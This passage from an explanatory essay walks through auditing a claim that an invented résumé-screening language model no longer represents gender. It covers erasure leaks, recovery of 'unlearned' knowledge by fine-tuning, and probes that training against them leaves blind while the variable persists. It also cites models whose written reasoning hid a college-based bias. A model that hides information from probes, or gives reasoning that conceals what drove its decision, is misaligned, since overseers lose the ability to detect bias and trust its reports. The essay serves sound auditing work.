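| One layer, all positions | The activations at all positions, taken together, are independent of gender. | Further training, or removal of the erasure step |
| The whole forward pass | No layer's activations depend on gender. | Further training |
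| The weights | The model has kept nothing it learned about recognising gender. | Only learning it again from new data |

Suppose the developer erases gender, g, perfectly from layer 20 at the last token, leaving only experience, s. The position of the applicant's name still holds g, so attention in the next layer can copy 0.5g from there to the last token, which then holds s + 0.5g. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports a milder version of this problem. It intervenes after the last block because later attention to unmodified positions partly undid earlier interventions.

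In a residual network, gender information can also get past the erasure through skip connections. Each block adds its output to a list of numbers, so erasing gender only from that output leaves any gender information already in the list. The developer has to erase gender after the addition.

Checking each position separately isn't enough either. One position could hold seniority, c, and another could hold the product zc. Each is independent of gender, but a later layer that reads both can multiply them to recover gender. The auditor therefore needs the activations at all positions to be jointly independent of gender, which is much harder to achieve because the combined activation for a long résumé can contain millions of numbers. If they are, everything later layers compute from them is independent of gender too.

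A model that generates text also needs the erasure applied at every step, because each new token enters at the first layer. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tried to make text less toxic by replacing the final activation with its decoder's output at each step. The text became unusable, and its perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807 (perplexity is higher when the original model assigns the text a lower probability). Passing activations through the encoder and decoder without changing their toxicity did similar damage, so the cause was imperfect reconstruction. The version that produced fluent text adds a correction to the original activation instead of replacing it, so the independence guarantee doesn't carry over.

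An auditor can claim that the whole forward pass is free of gender only for résumés from which someone has removed every cue.

### Recovery by fine-tuning

A model can lose a variable from one layer and still have most of what it needs to compute that variable. Suppose the lower layers of a model that screens job applicants compute experience s and gender g, and the next layer holds s + wg, where training has set w to 0. If experience and gender are independent, that next layer contains no information about gender, so every probe for gender on it will fail, even though the lower layers still compute gender.

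Someone then fine-tunes the screener on the biased ratings from the earlier example, s + 0.5g. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the gap between w and 0.5. After 7 steps, w has regained more than half of its final value, and after 22 steps, 90%. Only this one weight had to change, because the lower layers still computed which names usually belong to women.

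Fast recovery alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still in the weights, since the fine-tuning data might have taught it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separated the two explanations by fine-tuning language models on some of the facts that unlearning methods were supposed to have removed, then testing the models on others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so the methods had mostly made the facts harder to access.

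An auditor could adapt this test by fine-tuning the screener to state the applicant's gender on résumés with one set of first names, then testing it on other names whose spelling gives no clue to gender. The résumés should contain no other cues to gender. If the screener classifies the new names well, its weights still held the association between those names and gender. If it fails, the association may be gone, or this fine-tuning may not have been enough to bring it back.

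## A worked assessment of one claim

A company announces that, after training, its résumé screener does not represent gender. The company, the screener and their numbers are invented, but the figures from named studies are real. The screener is a language model that answers "interview" or "reject". While fine-tuning it on recruiters' ratings, the developer penalised a linear probe's gender reading at layer 20 and refitted the probe every 100 steps. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.50, which is the company's only evidence for its claim.

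An auditor reads the announcement as claim (c), that the layer does not encode gender. She counts gender as encoded only if someone could learn to predict it from the layer's activations on a few thousand résumés.

### A reading that training has targeted

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that gender is absent, given the zero reading. If absence and encoding were equally likely beforehand, it reduces to

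P(absent | zero) = P(zero | absent) / (P(zero | absent) + P(zero | encoded))

The auditor sets P(zero | absent) at 0.95, because the probe's reading falls inside its 95% range that often when the variable is absent. P(zero | encoded) depends on whether the model was trained against a probe. If it wasn't, an encoded variable would usually leave a linear trace, so she sets this probability at 0.10. With equal priors, the probability of absence is then 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90.

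This developer trained the model until the probe's AUROC fell to 0.50. Training could do that by removing gender or by moving it somewhere the probe doesn't read, as in the Countdown experiment of Fel and colleagues. She therefore sets P(zero | encoded) at 0.80, which makes the probability that gender is absent 0.95/1.75, or about 0.54. That is barely above the even odds she started with, whereas the same AUROC in an untouched model would have nearly settled the matter. The 0.80 is a judgement, but a more generous 0.50 would still raise the probability only to 0.66.

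This is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines as optimisation that destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Here the goal is a model that does not represent gender, and the proxy is a low probe reading.

They distinguish four mechanisms, and at least two could apply to the screener. In the "regressional" mechanism, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest to handle because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it, and the 0.80 is meant to make that correction. In the "extremal" mechanism, optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, which is harder to anticipate. Something like this happened when Fel and colleagues trained a model against a harmfulness probe for a long time. Some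 activations grew past a size limit beyond which the penalty ignored them, so the penalty could be low partly because it no longer covered those activations. A value of 0.80 borrowed from milder training runs could be too low for such a model.

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) reaches a similar verdict without prior probabilities. She asks that a claim agree with the data and that it would probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. The zero reading agrees with absence in both models. But if the layer still encoded gender, the probe would have revealed it with a probability of 0.90 in the untouched model and only 0.20 in the trained one. So in the trained model, the announcement would probably have passed the test even if it were false.

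Mayo also criticises tests that compare a hypothesis with only one of its rivals. If the auditor compared absence with "gender is still encoded along the probe's old direction", she might put the chance of a zero reading under that rival at 0.01, and absence would score 0.99. That figure would be correct for those two hypotheses but useless to her, because it leaves out every other way of encoding gender. Mayo further objects that likelihood ratios can ignore how researchers arrived at a result. The auditor's ratio accounts for the training only because she knew about it. Someone who saw the AUROC but not the training history would have used 0.10 and reported 0.90.

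The company can reply that penalties sometimes do erase a variable, as one of Fel and colleagues' did, at least partly, in the bird network. A theoretical version of this reply comes from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), which treats the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. In the case the paper calls benign, the goal and the discrepancy both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more. Selecting ever higher values of the proxy then keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases falls towards zero. If the goal and the discrepancy are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1, the goal accounts for about 80% of an extreme proxy value. In another case, where the discrepancy takes extreme values more often and tends to be large when the goal is small, the same selection drives the goal to its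 minimum. Nobody has shown which case training against a probe resembles.

The reply justifies giving the zero reading some weight, and the calculation does so by raising the probability of absence from 50% to 54%. The reply may also justify a higher starting probability. If earlier work with this penalty had made absence 70% likely before anyone looked at the probe, the zero reading would raise that to 73%. Nearly all the confidence would then come from the earlier work, which the company would have to present.

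### Probing the layer

The auditor fits her probes on 6,000 résumés and tests them on another 2,000, half from women and half from men. No first name appears in both sets. After each test, she estimates how probable the result was, *given her earlier results*, if the model encodes gender and if it does not.

| Evidence | AUROC | Probability if absent | Probability if encoded | Probability of absence afterwards |
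|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe used in training | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Quadratic probe on 50 directions | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| MLP probe, with controls | 0.71 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

For the refitted linear probe, she would have chosen a figure below 0.50 if the developer had frozen the training probe, because refitting has usually recovered the variable in models trained that way. But this developer kept refitting the training probe. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that regularly retraining a probe seems likely to produce models whose representations are hard to probe. Fel and colleagues' results support that worry for small networks but mostly not for language models, so she settles on an even chance.

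The quadratic probe also detects nothing. To check how much this result means, she adds a weak product code to the activations, outside the 50 directions that the probe reads, and the probe fails to detect it. The probe was therefore fairly likely to fail even if the layer encodes gender, so the probability that the layer does not encode it rises only to 0.78.

Then the MLP reaches 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.73. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a result so far from 0.5, but a mistake could, such as two versions of one person's résumé on both sides of the split. If she gave such a mistake a 5% chance, the probability of absence would be 0.31. She looks for near-duplicates and finds none, and an MLP trained on shuffled labels scores 0.50. These checks lower her estimate for a mistake to 0.5% and the probability of absence to 0.04. That probability stays above zero only because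 the result could still be wrong, since a genuine success would refute (c).

She uses the fitting data to choose the 50 directions that most affect the MLP's output, then reruns the quadratic probe on them. It scores 0.69, which suggests that the layer holds something like a product code. The result adds little to her confidence that gender is in the layer, because an undetected error in the data would have distorted both probes' scores.

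Ignoring this kind of overlap would have caused a larger error earlier. If she had treated the refitted linear probe as a fresh test of an untouched model, with a 0.10 chance of missing an encoded variable, she would have reached 0.92 after that one result. Two more such probes at neighbouring layers would have taken her to 0.999. But a single non-linear code carried from layer to layer would make all three probes miss the variable.

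The figures in the table are also too uncertain to justify two decimal places. If she replaces the 0.50 for the refitted probe with anything from 0.30 to 0.80, the probability of absence ranges from 0.86 to 0.69 before the MLP result and from 0.07 to 0.03 after it. Her judgement about that number therefore matters a lot when she has only the failed probes, and very little once the MLP probe succeeds.

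Next she fits linear probes at later layers. At layer 24, a probe predicts gender with an AUROC of 0.66, or 0.65 when she switches off attention to other token positions in the layers in between. The screener's own layers are therefore turning the hidden code back into a linear one. This makes it more plausible that the screener uses gender, though it could also decode gender without using it.

### Swapping the gender on the résumé

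For claim (d), the auditor needs a separate hypothesis. She counts the screener as using gender if changing it alters at least 1% of interview decisions beyond the effect of changing the name. She starts from even odds and thinks the result at layer 24 is twice as likely if the screener uses gender as if it doesn't, which raises her probability that it does to 0.67.

A real audit shows what size of effect to look for. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 13 language models to accept or reject fictitious applicants for real job postings. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of applicants who differed in gender and first name. The gap in acceptance rates ranged from 1.92 percentage points in favour of men (GPT-3.5-turbo) to 5.80 in favour of women (Claude 3 Haiku), and two models showed no detectable gap.

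They used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the man and the woman receive different decisions. If the decisions favour the man in b pairs and the woman in c pairs, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the man in 1,750 pairs and the woman in 827, so the statistic is about 330.

The auditor edits 4,000 résumés. Her controls follow *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in language models that triage emergency patients. *EQUITRIAGE* swapped names within one gender, changed the gender while keeping the name, and measured random variation, since these models can give different answers to the same text even at their most deterministic setting.

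| Change to the résumé | Decisions that changed, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|
| None (a second run) | 5 |
| Another name of the same gender | 66 |
| Pronouns and other gender words, same name | 8 |
| Name, pronouns and other gender words | 69 |

In the last row, the decisions favour the man in 31 of the changed pairs and the woman in 38, which gives a McNemar statistic of 0.52. The gap is 0.2 points in favour of women, with a 95% interval from 0.6 points in favour of women to 0.2 in favour of men. Opposite effects don't seem to be cancelling out either, since the split between men and women is 16 to 19 among senior applicants and 15 to 19 among junior ones. Changing the gender along with the name altered only three more decisions than changing the name alone. Allowing for sampling error, gender could account for about 26 decisions, or 0.65%, which is below her threshold of 1%.

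She runs the same pairs through the screener as it was before the penalty. This time 300 decisions change, 210 in favour of the man and 90 in favour of the woman, a gap of 3 points. The test can therefore detect the use of gender when it is present, as Mayo's second condition requires. The training probe could not do this. A result this close to the name control would have a probability of at most about 0.05 if the trained screener still changed 1% of decisions because of gender, and 0.95 if it did not use gender. The probability that the trained screener uses gender therefore falls from 0.67 to about 0.10.

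Effects below the threshold remain possible. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 0.18 points in one model, Gemma-4-31B, and the auditor's 4,000 pairs are too few to exclude a gap that small. With as many pairs as Gao and colleagues had, and the same share of changed decisions, the auditor's interval would extend only about 0.12 points on either side.

The prompt matters as well. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models anti-bias instructions that worked in simple tests. When they added a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models also favoured some applicants because of the college listed on an otherwise anonymous résumé, and their written reasoning showed no sign of it. The auditor used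 only the company's current prompt and left out résumés that name a single-sex school, because the swap would have contradicted them, so her result doesn't cover new prompts or those applicants.

Karvonen and Marks also report a real result similar to the invented one. They shifted activations along linear directions for race and gender to a neutral midpoint, and the gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1%. So a linear intervention can greatly change hiring decisions, whether or not a non-linear trace of race or gender remains.

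### What the company may say

The evidence refutes the claim "our screener does not represent gender" in sense (c). It supports a narrower statement: "In 4,000 tested résumés, under our current prompt, changing the applicant's gender altered interview decisions hardly more often than changing the name alone. Layer 20 still encodes gender in a form that linear probes miss." Each wording below is for a model that meets the minimum evidence requirement for that claim.

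| Claim | Minimum evidence | Result that would refute it | Wording the evidence can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) This probe fails | The unchanged probe scores at chance on unseen inputs, with an interval | The same probe predicts gender, even with its sign reversed | "The probe from training no longer predicts gender at layer 20." |
| (b) No linear probe works at this layer | New linear probes score at chance, overall and within rating groups, and the same procedure succeeds on the original model | Any linear probe beats chance on unseen inputs | "New linear probes at layer 20 scored 0.51, with an interval from 0.485 to 0.535." |
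| (c) The layer does not encode gender | A proof, from how the network computes the layer, that its activations are independent of gender | Any probe beats chance and passes its controls | With the proof: "Layer 20 is independent of gender." With failed probes only: "The linear, quadratic and MLP probes in this audit did not recover gender." |
| (d) The model does not use gender | Edited pairs differ no more than name-swap controls, in every subgroup, and the test detects use in a model known to use gender | Changing only gender shifts the output by more than the controls do | "On these résumés and this prompt, any effect of gender was too small for the test to detect." The statement should give the limit. |
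| (e) The model nowhere encodes gender | The inputs contain no cue to gender | A probe succeeds at any layer or token position | "The model received résumés from which a separate model could not infer gender." |
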